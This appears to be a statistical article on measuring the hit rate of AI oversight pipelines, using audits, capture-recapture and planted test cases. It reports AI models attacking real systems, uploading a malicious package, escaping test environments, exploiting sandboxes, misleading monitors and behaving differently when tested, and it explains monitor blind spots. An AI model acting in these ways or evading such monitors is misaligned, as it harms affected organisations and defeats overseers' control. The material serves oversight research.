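The top line is the share of all transcripts that are both flagged and harmful. The bottom line is the prevalence, split into the harmful transcripts that the monitor flagged and those it missed. The organisation knows what share of transcripts the monitor flagged. It doesn't know what share of all unflagged transcripts are harmful, so it substitutes the share among those that people checked. In the example, this gives

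estimated misses = 98,921 unflagged × (2 found ÷ 9,892 checked) = 20

The corrected hit rate is 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%.

The substitution works only if the checked transcripts are typical of the unchecked ones with the same flag status. Staff may choose what to check using anything the organisation recorded, such as the monitor's score, as long as the analyst does the calculation separately for each level of the score. The correction fails if the choice depends on something unrecorded that is related to harm. Suppose staff check 1,000 unflagged transcripts because they seemed odd, and find five harmful ones. The formula treats those transcripts as typical, so it estimates 495 misses and a hit rate of 14%.

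Alonzo gives a medical example in which 487 emergency patients had an ultrasound test for coronary disease. Only 78 went on to the definitive test, including 62.5% of those with a positive ultrasound and 7% of those with a negative one. Among those 78, the ultrasound had detected 74% of those with the disease. The correction lowers this to 24%. But doctors probably had other reasons to worry about the few patients they sent on after a negative result, in which case 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the hit rate could be anywhere from 10% to 83%.

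In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues described a closely related problem in machine learning, called selective labels, which also affected the bail experiment. Corrections for it usually assume that every case has some chance of being checked, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls rarely reasonable. If nobody ever checks unflagged transcripts, the assumption fails completely, and there are no labels for those transcripts on which to base a correction.

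A model trained only on checked cases can also perform badly on unchecked ones. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained models on heart recordings from patients whom doctors had sent for invasive testing. The models' area under the ROC curve was 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested ones, which is worse than guessing. Schubert and colleagues argue that doctors test someone with a normal-looking recording only when other signs worry them, so the models learned to associate normal recordings with disease. The two groups had different outcome measures, which may explain some of the drop. Still, an organisation that trains its monitor on reviewers' past verdicts shouldn't assume that the monitor's scores mean the same thing for unreviewed transcripts as for reviewed ones.

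### What a random audit can establish

Choosing unflagged transcripts at random makes the checked ones typical by design. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, without further assumptions, only checks of unflagged cases can put an upper limit on the number of misses. For example, two batches could have identical flagged transcripts, while every unflagged transcript is harmless in one batch and harmful in the other. Someone who checks only flagged transcripts sees the same evidence in both, so no calculation from that evidence can tell the batches apart.

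Suppose an auditor who never makes mistakes reads 1,000 of the 98,921 unflagged transcripts. With 20 harmful ones in the pool, the auditor will find 0.2 on average, and will find none about 82% of the time. If a share p of the pool is harmful, the chance of finding none in n random transcripts is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

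If an audit of 1,000 unflagged transcripts finds no harmful ones, the upper bound on the harmful share is about 0.3%, or 297 of all the unflagged transcripts. The monitor's hit rate could therefore be as low as 80 ÷ (80 + 297), or 21%.

The corrected estimate is no more useful than the bound at this sample size. Finding no harmful transcripts gives an estimated hit rate of 100%, finding one gives 45%, and finding two gives 29%, so no result comes close to the true 80%. Cronin and Vickers (2008) warn about this instability in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They describe a study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

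A larger audit improves the estimate only slowly. In the example, ruling out 100 or more misses would take nearly 3,000 reviews without finding a miss, which is over a year's work for a team that reads 50 transcripts a week. That would show only that the hit rate was at least about 44%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that clever sampling can't avoid this work when there are no misses to find. The number of unflagged cases to check grows in proportion to the pool's size divided by the number of misses to be ruled out.

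Random audits work much better when misses are more common. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in AI software, checked 600 of the 6,729 records its initial filter had excluded and found four that were relevant, which implies about 45 among all the exclusions. The filter had kept 264 relevant records, so its estimated hit rate was 85%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 95%. About 0.7% of the excluded records were relevant, more than 30 times the share of harmful transcripts among the unflagged ones in the running example.

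All of these bounds assume that auditors recognise harm when they see it. The reviewer in the running example would recognise only five of the 20 harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. If that reviewer did the audit and found none, the bound would be four times as high, at about 1,190 misses, and the monitor's hit rate could be as low as 6%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly extend their bound to imperfect auditors, but the organisation must know the minimum share of harmful cases that its auditors recognise. Planted cases can help measure this share.

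False confirmations distort the estimate in the other direction, as they do when reviewers' verdicts serve as the answer key. Every apparent miss therefore needs thorough investigation before the analyst extrapolates from it.

### Auditing suspicious cases more heavily

An auditor can find more misses by sampling more heavily from the unflagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor then weights each harmful transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection. A harmful transcript that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten, because on average there are nine others like it that the auditor didn't read.

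Lowering the monitor's threshold as described earlier would flag another 10 harmful and 1,998 harmless transcripts, so those 2,008 lie just below the current threshold. Suppose the auditor devotes 800 of the 1,000 reviews to them.

| Unflagged transcripts | Number | Harmful | Audited | Average number found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 2,008 | 10 | 800 | 4 | 2.5 |
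| All others | 96,913 | 10 | 200 | 0.02 | 485 |

The auditor now finds about four harmful transcripts, 20 times as many as with a simple random sample, and can use these near misses to judge whether a lower threshold would be worth the extra reviews. However, the estimate of total misses is usually about 10, half the true number, because the auditor finds nothing among the low-scoring transcripts. About one time in 50, the auditor finds a harmful transcript there, which counts as 485 and raises the estimate to around 495. The estimate is therefore correct when averaged over many audits, although it is nearly always wrong in any one of them.

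Concentrating reviews on high-scoring transcripts also weakens the worst-case bound. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 200 low-scoring transcripts, there could still be up to about 1,450 harmful ones in the low-scoring group, so a team that wants to bound the total number of misses should spread its reviews more evenly.

High scores are a good guide to the harmful cases a monitor misses only if it gives those cases at least slightly raised scores. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting money laundering, a language model correctly flagged 410 illicit payments that a conventional classifier had missed. The classifier's average score for those payments was 0.13, far below its threshold of 0.80. An audit concentrated just below 0.80 would probably have missed most of them.

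### A second detector and capture-recapture

A second detector can search the whole pool for harmful cases, including ones the monitor missed. The overlap between its findings and the monitor's provides an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then see what share of a second catch is marked. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers adapted the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's findings as a catch.

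If the monitor finds n₁ harmful cases, the second detector finds n₂ and both find m, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

The formula assumes that the second detector finds the same share of the cases the monitor caught (m ÷ n₁) as of all harmful cases (n₂ ÷ N). When the counts are small, analysts use Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, to reduce bias.

Suppose the second detector finds 65 of the 100 harmful transcripts. If its errors were unrelated to the monitor's, about 52 of those 65 would be among the monitor's 80, and the formula would correctly give 80 × 65 ÷ 52 = 100. Suppose instead that it shares the weaknesses of the reviewer in the running example, who would recognise 60 of the 80 transcripts the monitor flagged but only five of the 20 it missed. The estimate is then 80 × 65 ÷ 60, or about 87. Together the two detectors have found 85, so the estimate implies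 that about two remain, when the true number is 15. Harmful cases that are hard for both detectors reduce the number found without reducing the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out.

The monitor's implied hit rate is 92%, the same inflated figure as when the reviewer's verdicts were used as the answer key. The figures match because both calculations measure the share of the other judge's 65 correct findings that the monitor also flagged.

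Undercounts in practice can be larger. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviews by two language models of material containing 150 known errors. One review found 56 errors and the other found 64, with 35 found by both. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 102 errors, with 17 missed by both reviews, but the number missed by both was actually 65. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found the same tendency in safety monitors, with 15 of 21 pairs missing the same harmful requests more often than unrelated errors would predict.

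One response is to accept that the errors overlap and estimate a range. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) describes methods that do this by assuming a limit on how strongly the detectors depend on each other. In the example, the second detector recognised 75% of the harmful transcripts that the monitor caught. If it also recognised 75% of those the monitor missed, its five extra findings would imply about seven misses. If it recognised only 25%, they would imply 20. An analyst who assumes that the rate lies between 25% and 75% could report a hit rate of 80% to 92% for the monitor. The two detectors' results can't confirm that assumption, but planted cases could help to test it.

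The detectors will share fewer blind spots if they use different evidence, for example if one reads transcripts and the other checks server logs for unauthorised connections.

False positives cause the opposite error. If an analyst compared all 1,079 of the monitor's flags with a perfect list of the 100 harmful transcripts, the overlap would be 80 and the estimated total would be 1,349, when only 100 exist. Reviewers therefore have to verify each detector's flags before anyone counts them, which can be a lot of work. In *AMLworld-Compact*, the language model that found the extra 410 illicit payments also wrongly flagged 2,064 legitimate ones that the classifier had cleared. Those counts come from a selected set of payments, so the ratio of false to correct flags could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

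### Reports from outside the pipeline

Customers, affected companies and outside researchers sometimes discover harm that the monitor missed. One confirmed report of harm in an unflagged transcript proves that the monitor's hit rate is below 100% and gives the organisation a real miss to study. One report can't show how many other misses there are, because nobody knows what share of harmful cases outsiders notice and report.

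The absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic knew of three organisations affected by Claude's break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two that the company had managed to reach had noticed. In one of these incidents, the Python package registry's security systems removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but the removal did not alert Anthropic to what Claude had done.

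An organisation can still learn where to look from outside events. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during tests the institute itself was running. A company's search of its own records can miss what its models do elsewhere, as in those tests.

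### Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet activity

Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. Its first search of past transcripts covered 141,006 test runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Within about a day, the search found three incidents involving six runs.

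Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set with internet access that the search had missed. Scanning that set revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems.

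The failure appears to have been one of coverage, since the missed transcripts were not among those Anthropic had identified as having possible internet access. If so, even a perfect audit of the original 141,006 runs would not have found the fourth incident. An estimate of misses applies only to the pool the auditor samples from.

Anthropic then ran the wider search described earlier, in which a first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

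This is good evidence that the searched transcripts don't contain many similar incidents. A model that attacks a system over the internet will usually leave a web or IP address in its transcript, so the first scan was well suited to finding this kind of harm. The wider pool also included reinforcement learning environments, many non-cybersecurity evaluations and the logs of subagents, which makes another gap like the one in July less likely.

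The wider search is much weaker evidence that exactly four incidents occurred. The July search found three incidents, and the wider search found those three plus one more. If we treat the searches as two samples, capture-recapture gives a total of four. But Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the wider search, and both searches relied on AI agents or models that may share blind spots. All four incidents also happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, so a search that could find one was likely to find the others. Finding all four is therefore little evidence that the search could find a different kind of incident.

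The first scan also set aside about 472 million transcripts, too many for random auditing to rule out a handful of serious incidents. Finding none in a random sample of 1,000 would still be consistent with 1.4 million incidents overall, and ruling out even ten would take about 140 million reviews. Confidence in the transcripts it set aside has to come from the argument that such attacks leave web or IP addresses behind, which engineers could check by comparing transcripts with independent network logs.

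The main uncertainty about the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed is whether the reasoning in some of them misled Claude, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitors in a later test. A random audit would be more practical here, especially if auditors gave extra weight to transcripts where a model claimed to be in a simulation.

The search result also doesn't cover less severe incidents. Anthropic separately found that models in its internal tests had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, without compromising any outside systems. METR's investigation may provide a more independent check on both findings, because Anthropic agreed to give METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

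## Testing each stage with planted cases

Random audits find few harmful cases in the running example because only 20 of the 98,921 unflagged transcripts are harmful. Instead of searching for these rare cases, an organisation can test the pipeline with planted cases, which are harmful cases it constructs and inserts itself. Because it already knows these cases are harmful, it can see at which step each one is missed.

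### Following planted cases through the pipeline

Someone outside the review team should write the cases and keep a private list of them. For each case, the list records whether the monitor examined it, whether the monitor flagged it, whether it passed any later filters, whether a person read it, whether that person confirmed it and whether anyone acted. It also records when each step happened.

Suppose the organisation in the running example plants 90 harmful transcripts and gets these results:

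| Step | Planted cases | Share of the previous step | 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 90 | | |
| Monitor examined it | 90 | 100% | 96–100% |
| Monitor flagged it | 72 | 80% | 71–87% |
| A person read it | 72 | 100% | 95–100% |
| The person confirmed it | 54 | 75% | 64–84% |
| Someone acted on it | 51 | 94% | 85–98% |

The four shares from examination to confirmation estimate the first four terms of the chain rule, and their product, 60%, is the pipeline's hit rate. The last row estimates the fifth term, action after confirmation. The reviewer's hit rate is 54 out of 72, because dividing by 90 would count the monitor's 18 misses against the reviewer.

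A planted case tests only the steps after the point where it enters the pipeline. If staff feed it straight to the monitor, it can't measure coverage, and if they put it in the review queue, it tests only the reviewer. Even a case that enters at the start measures coverage only for its own kind of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says that one of Anthropic's monitors examined 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding set-ups, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in that other traffic. A test that planted cases only in the coding set-ups would have greatly overstated coverage of the traffic where those incidents happened.

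Planted cases can also reveal that a component has stopped working. According to rud.is, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback contractors without the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags. An absence of flags could mean that the classifiers were off or that nobody was misbehaving, and one blatant planted case a week would have shown which. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now considers it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about, which is a good reason to plant cases in every kind of traffic.

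The share of all planted cases caught within a day is a more useful measure of speed than the average time to confirmation. Suppose reviewers confirmed 54 of 90 planted cases, 45 of them within a day. The pipeline then caught 50% of planted cases within a day. An average over the 54 confirmed cases would leave out the 36 that nobody caught, and it would improve if reviewers gave up on the slow ones.

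The last step, the staff response, is awkward to test because a planted case shouldn't shut down a real project. The person who holds the list of planted cases can stop the shutdown once staff have ordered it. This shows that staff responded, but not that their response would have worked.

### How many cases the test needs

The number of planted cases needed for a 95% margin of error m around a hit rate p is approximately

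n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

For a hit rate of 75% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 72 cases. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many, or 288.

To get 72 planted cases to reviewers, the organisation must plant more than 72. If the monitor flags 80% of them and there is no filter, the organisation needs to plant 90. If a filter discarded half of the flagged cases, the organisation would need to plant 180. The 72 cases that reach reviewers are enough to estimate the hit rate of the review team as a whole, but judging each reviewer separately takes about 72 cases per person.

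A small team like Anthropic's, which reads 50 transcripts a week, would need more than 14 weeks to read 72 planted cases at five a week. The monitor or its filters may well change in that time, and the final figure would then combine results from several versions of the pipeline.

Testing the automated stages separately is faster. Running thousands of planted transcripts through the monitor and filters takes computing time but no human attention, and staff can then give reviewers a small random sample of the transcripts that get through. The sample must come from those transcripts because the chain rule uses the reviewers' hit rate on cases that the earlier stages let through.

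Harmful planted cases can't measure false alarms, so the test also needs transcripts that the organisation knows to be harmless.

### Threat images in airport screening

Airports have been planting test cases in live screening for more than twenty years. Threat image projection (TIP) software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, or shows an image of a bag that doesn't exist. The screener doesn't know when this will happen. Screeners who raise the alarm see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who don't see a message that they missed it.

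Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined whether threat image projection results are good enough to judge individual screeners in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. They recommended pooling results to get a large enough sample and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners have to find. Scores also depend on the object's angle, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is, so a screener who gets harder images will look less able than a colleague. The same would apply to two transcript reviewers who received different planted cases.

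With enough data, threat image projection (TIP) can detect a change in performance. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007), in *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners*, found that screeners caught more TIP threats after computer-based training, including threats that the training had not included.

The evidence that feedback from planted cases improves people's performance is less direct. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, had people search simulated baggage images in a laboratory. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Threat image projection (TIP) shows planted threats less frequently than those bursts showed targets, so it may help less.

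Feedback after every trial could also backfire. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, it was associated with a larger prevalence effect, possibly because most feedback rewards the answer "harmless" when nearly every case is harmless. Feedback on planted threats avoids this problem, which is a reason to tell transcript reviewers which planted cases they caught and missed.

TIP measures only the person at the X-ray machine. An AI oversight pipeline has several automated stages before the human reviewer, and companies have so far published much more about those stages than about the reviewer.

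### What AI companies have published

GovAI's study of offline monitoring, by Jørgensen and Homewood, found that OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, constructed transcripts of harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. As far as the researchers knew, no other company had published anything about its offline monitoring. They concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's monitoring worked.

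One objection to Anthropic's figures was that they measure how often the monitors flag a synthetic attack, but not how often the attack reaches a person, since later filters can discard it. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence of the monitor's overall hit rate if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose employees in the running example reported ten blatant transcripts out of the 100 harmful ones. The monitor could flag all ten and score 100%, although its hit rate across all 100 is 80%.

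GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a real misaligned AI might attempt.

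The second and third figures are informative only if the company follows the fifth recommendation. The fourth figure matters because a perfect offline pipeline can still be too slow. OpenAI says that higher-severity cases go to a person within 30 minutes, but this covers only cases its system catches.

Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives detection rates on many sets of test cases. Some of the cases came from a METR staff member who had access to internal systems and spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring. According to METR (2026), the exercise produced transcripts of covert attacks that could be used in later tests. The table shows selected results for the newer version of the prompt-reading monitor.

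| Test cases | Monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with models deliberately trained to be misaligned | Output-only | 3 of 3 |
| Stealthy attempts at a hidden harmful task | Output-only | 96% |
| Single synthetic outputs with misaligned reasoning | Output-only | 72% |
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Prompt-reading | 100% |
| Attack transcripts written by people in an internal exercise | Prompt-reading | 5 of 5 |
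| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | Prompt-reading | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack strategy from the METR exercise | Prompt-reading | About 0% |

Both monitors flagged only about 1% of ordinary traffic, so these hit rates don't come from flagging everything. But no single hit rate from the table can be used in the chain rule, because the results range from about 0% to 100% and the right value depends on which test cases a real attack would resemble. Anthropic judged that the prompt-reading monitor's hit rate was probably high, but acknowledged that it could be very low against a model that knew certain strategies.

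Anthropic also ran a small test of what happens after a flag, putting the five attack transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's traffic. The second stage of the pipeline surfaced four. This is the kind of figure needed to follow the second recommendation, but with only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from under 30% to over 99%. It is also unclear which stage missed the fifth transcript. An earlier version of the monitor had flagged only four of the five, so the miss can be attributed to the second stage only if the newer version was running.

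The company did not run a similar test on flags from the output-only monitor. It regularly changed the filters without checking how many harmful cases each new version lost. It also ran no end-to-end test on transcripts generated to be adversarial.

The August risk report added figures for the second stage, but in it Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the later stages, summarisation and human review (cited in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

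The filters and summaries between the monitors and the human reviewers screen out most flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. If these stages ranked harmful cases no better than chance, Anthropic would need about 144,000 flagged planted cases for 72 to reach a person. They presumably do far better than chance, but a test with five transcripts is too small to measure how much better.

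As a result, outsiders can roughly estimate coverage and the share flagged. Their estimate of the share reaching a person is very uncertain, and they cannot estimate the share confirmed. Anthropic said in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that it expected to publish such reports every three to six months. Repeating the same test with planted cases for each report would show whether changes to the filters had made them better or worse.

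### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

A pipeline's hit rate on planted cases can differ from its hit rate on real cases if the mixture of blatant and subtle harm differs. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of blatant harm and 50% of subtle harm. If 80% of the planted cases are blatant, the test gives a hit rate of 82%. If only 40% of real cases are blatant, the hit rate on real cases is 66%. Reporting each kind of case separately solves this problem when the real mixture is unknown, but takes about 72 cases of each kind to get the same precision.

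Real incidents are the obvious models for planted cases. The monitor flagged five of the seven real transcripts in Anthropic's test set and all of the synthetic dangerous ones. Seven cases are too few to show that real misbehaviour is harder to detect, but the result is a reason to collect more. Transcripts found because a monitor flagged them will also be easier for that monitor to catch than those found another way.

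Constructed transcripts can also be more complete than real ones. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face, estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. A test with complete transcripts would overstate how well reviewers do when some of the evidence is missing.

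If reviewers can recognise planted cases by their style, their hit rate will be too high. An AI monitor could pick up the same clues. To guard against this, the organisation can construct harmless transcripts in the same way as the harmful ones, so that a reviewer who notices that a transcript is artificial still has to work out whether it is harmful. The test needs harmless transcripts anyway to measure the false-alarm rate. The organisation can also ask reviewers afterwards which transcripts they thought were planted, and trust the hit rate more if they can't tell.

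A honeypot is a live task that gives the monitored AI an opportunity to misbehave. Any misbehaviour is the model's own, but the model may behave well because it suspects a test. A transcript that somebody else constructed avoids this problem because the monitored AI can't react to it. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, reports that frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The experts disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful.

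Anthropic relies mainly on monitored real use to deal with this problem, since a model doing real work isn't in a test. When it also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, but the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited.

These doubts matter most for estimating how often a model misbehaves. Constructed transcripts can't measure that, but they can show whether the pipeline would catch misbehaviour if it happened. They should be kept out of training data, because future models could learn from them what the monitor looks for. Anthropic left the details of some known weaknesses out of its public report partly to keep them out of training data as well.

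### Whether planting changes the reviewers

Planted cases make harm more common in the queue, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the running example, adding 72 planted cases to the 1,079 flagged transcripts raises the harmful share from 7.4% to about 13%. A reviewer who adjusted exactly as signal detection theory recommends would require about half as much evidence before confirming, but their ability to tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones (d′) would stay the same.

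| | Without planted cases | With 72 planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's hit rate | 75% | 83% |
| Reviewer's false-alarm rate | 5% | 9% |
| Real harmful transcripts confirmed | 60 | 66 |
| Harmless transcripts confirmed | 50 | 86 |

The 83% would accurately measure the reviewer's performance during the test but would be too high for the weeks after it. Real reviewers may adjust less than this, or more if they know a test is under way.

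An organisation could keep the harmful share at 7.4% by adding about 900 harmless transcripts, but a team that reads 50 a week would need 18 weeks to review them. Planting a few cases all the time, as airports do, is better. The measured hit rate then reflects the team's normal work, and any extra alertness helps the team catch real cases too. In the example, the reviewer catches six more harmful transcripts but also makes 36 more false confirmations, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false confirmation.

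### Tests by outside assessors

A company that writes its own planted cases, runs the test and publishes the result has an interest in a good score. It may also not think of attacks that an outsider would try. The METR exercise found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, although METR concluded that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's earlier report on sabotage risk.

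That exercise tested coverage and the monitors. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account of it does not mention assessing escalation and review, and recommend that future assessors examine both. Assessors could look at which flags the filters discard, how long the remaining flags wait for review, and what reviewers did with past cases. They could also plant cases without telling the reviewers or the people who maintain the monitor, as long as someone at the company knows enough to prevent a false emergency.

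Such tests became more feasible in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had employee-like access to the company. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Neither arrangement guarantees a test of the human reviewers.

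Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because companies' systems change so quickly. Measuring the reviewers also requires it, to keep planted cases a small share of what they read. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week would read 150 during a three-week visit, and 72 planted cases would make up almost half of them. Over a year, the same 72 cases would be less than 3% of what the team read.

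## Formulas for dividing credit and failure

The pipeline in the running example catches 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts. Planted cases can show where the pipeline misses the other 40, but dividing credit for the catches or blame for the misses also requires a rule. The available rules give very different answers for the same pipeline because each compares it with a different alternative.

### The first stage that failed

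The simplest rule assigns each missed transcript to the first stage that failed on it. The monitor failed to flag 20 harmful transcripts and the reviewer dismissed another 20, so each accounts for half of the misses.

Researchers who trace failures in multi-agent AI systems use a stricter version. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and picks the earliest one when there are several. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also looks for the earliest error that caused the failure. This error is hard to find; according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in the 2025 paper identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

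Correcting one error at a time gives a different count for the running example. All 20 of the reviewer's dismissals are decisive, because those transcripts would have been caught if the reviewer had confirmed them. But if the monitor had flagged the 20 it missed, the reviewer would have recognised only five. For the other 15, no single correction would have helped.

The simple count also depends on the order of the stages. Suppose the reviewer read all 100,000 transcripts and the monitor then checked the ones the reviewer found suspicious. The reviewer would miss 35 harmful transcripts, and the monitor would wrongly clear five of the remaining 65. The pipeline would miss the same 40, but the count would now assign 35 to the reviewer and five to the monitor. First-failure counts help in choosing which transcripts each team should study, but they are a poor way to compare the monitor's performance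 with the reviewer's.

### Splitting the logarithm

Taking logarithms turns the chain rule's product, here 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, into a sum:

log(0.60) = log(0.80) + log(0.75)

−0.511 = −0.223 − 0.288

The monitor's share of the loss is 0.223 ÷ 0.511, or about 44%, and the reviewer's is about 56%. The reviewer's share is larger because the reviewer lost 20 of 80 transcripts, a higher proportion than the monitor's 20 of 100. The shares stay the same whichever stage comes first, as long as each keeps its hit rate. The method also extends to longer pipelines. A filter that discarded half of the flagged harmful transcripts would add −0.693 to the sum, a larger loss than the monitor's and reviewer's combined.

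The rule measures loss against a pipeline that catches everything. It ignores false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every transcript would be assigned none of the loss. It also can't show how many more catches an organisation would gain by improving either stage.

### What an improvement would add

The gain from adding ten percentage points to either hit rate is easy to calculate:

monitor: 100 × (0.90 × 0.75) − 60 = 7.5 more catches

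reviewer: 100 × (0.80 × 0.85) − 60 = 8 more catches

The gains are so close that the organisation should probably choose whichever improvement costs less, but the figure for the monitor assumes that the reviewer would recognise 75% of the newly flagged transcripts. If the reviewer recognised only 25%, the rate for the 20 transcripts that the monitor now misses, the gain would be 2.5. A team can measure this rate by sending reviewers the planted cases that the monitor failed to flag.

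In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) ran this kind of test on an image-captioning system. One component listed what was in the image, another wrote possible captions from the list, and a third chose the best caption. Online workers corrected one component's output, and the rest of the system then ran as usual.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
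|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Listing what is in the image | 68.0% |
| Writing captions | 59.3% |
| Choosing the best caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The component that chose the caption mattered more than the listing component, contrary to what the designers had expected. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so the interaction was small on average, though it could be large in single cases. When workers corrected the list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the caption got worse because the writing component rated such a bear as unlikely and described a person instead.

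Improving one stage of an oversight pipeline can backfire too, as when the monitor's lower threshold gave a hurried reviewer a longer queue.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the value that a group produces in 1953. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. With a monitor and a reviewer there are only two orders, so

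monitor's credit = ½ × (value of monitor alone) + ½ × (value of both − value of reviewer alone)

and the reviewer's credit follows the same pattern. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, set out the four conditions that lead to this formula. The shares must add up to the total, and a member who never adds anything must get nothing. Members who always add the same amount must get equal shares, and the credit for two results together must equal the sum of the credits for each. Only the Shapley value meets all four.

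To use it, the organisation must decide what would happen if the monitor or the reviewer were missing. Suppose the organisation would act on every flag if it had no reviewer. If it had no monitor, the reviewer would read 1,079 randomly chosen transcripts, about one of which would be harmful, and would still confirm 75% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. The last column below counts each catch as 10 and each wrongful action as −1.

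| Present | Harmful caught | Wrongful actions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor alone | 80 | 999 | −199 |
| Reviewer alone | 0.8 | 54 | −45.8 |
| Both | 60 | 50 | 550 |

If only catches count, the credits are

monitor: ½ × 80 + ½ × (60 − 0.8) = 69.6

reviewer: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (60 − 80) = −9.6

With the values in the last column, they are

monitor: ½ × (−199) + ½ × (550 + 45.8) = about 198

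reviewer: ½ × (−45.8) + ½ × (550 + 199) = about 352

The reviewer's credit changes sign because a reviewer behind a gatekeeper can only remove flags. Adding the reviewer to the monitor loses 20 catches but prevents 949 wrongful actions, and counting only catches leaves out that benefit. At these rates, the reviewer's credit is positive as long as a catch is worth less than about 47 wrongful actions. The monitor's credit is negative if a catch is worth less than about seven wrongful actions, because acting on every flag would then do so much harm.

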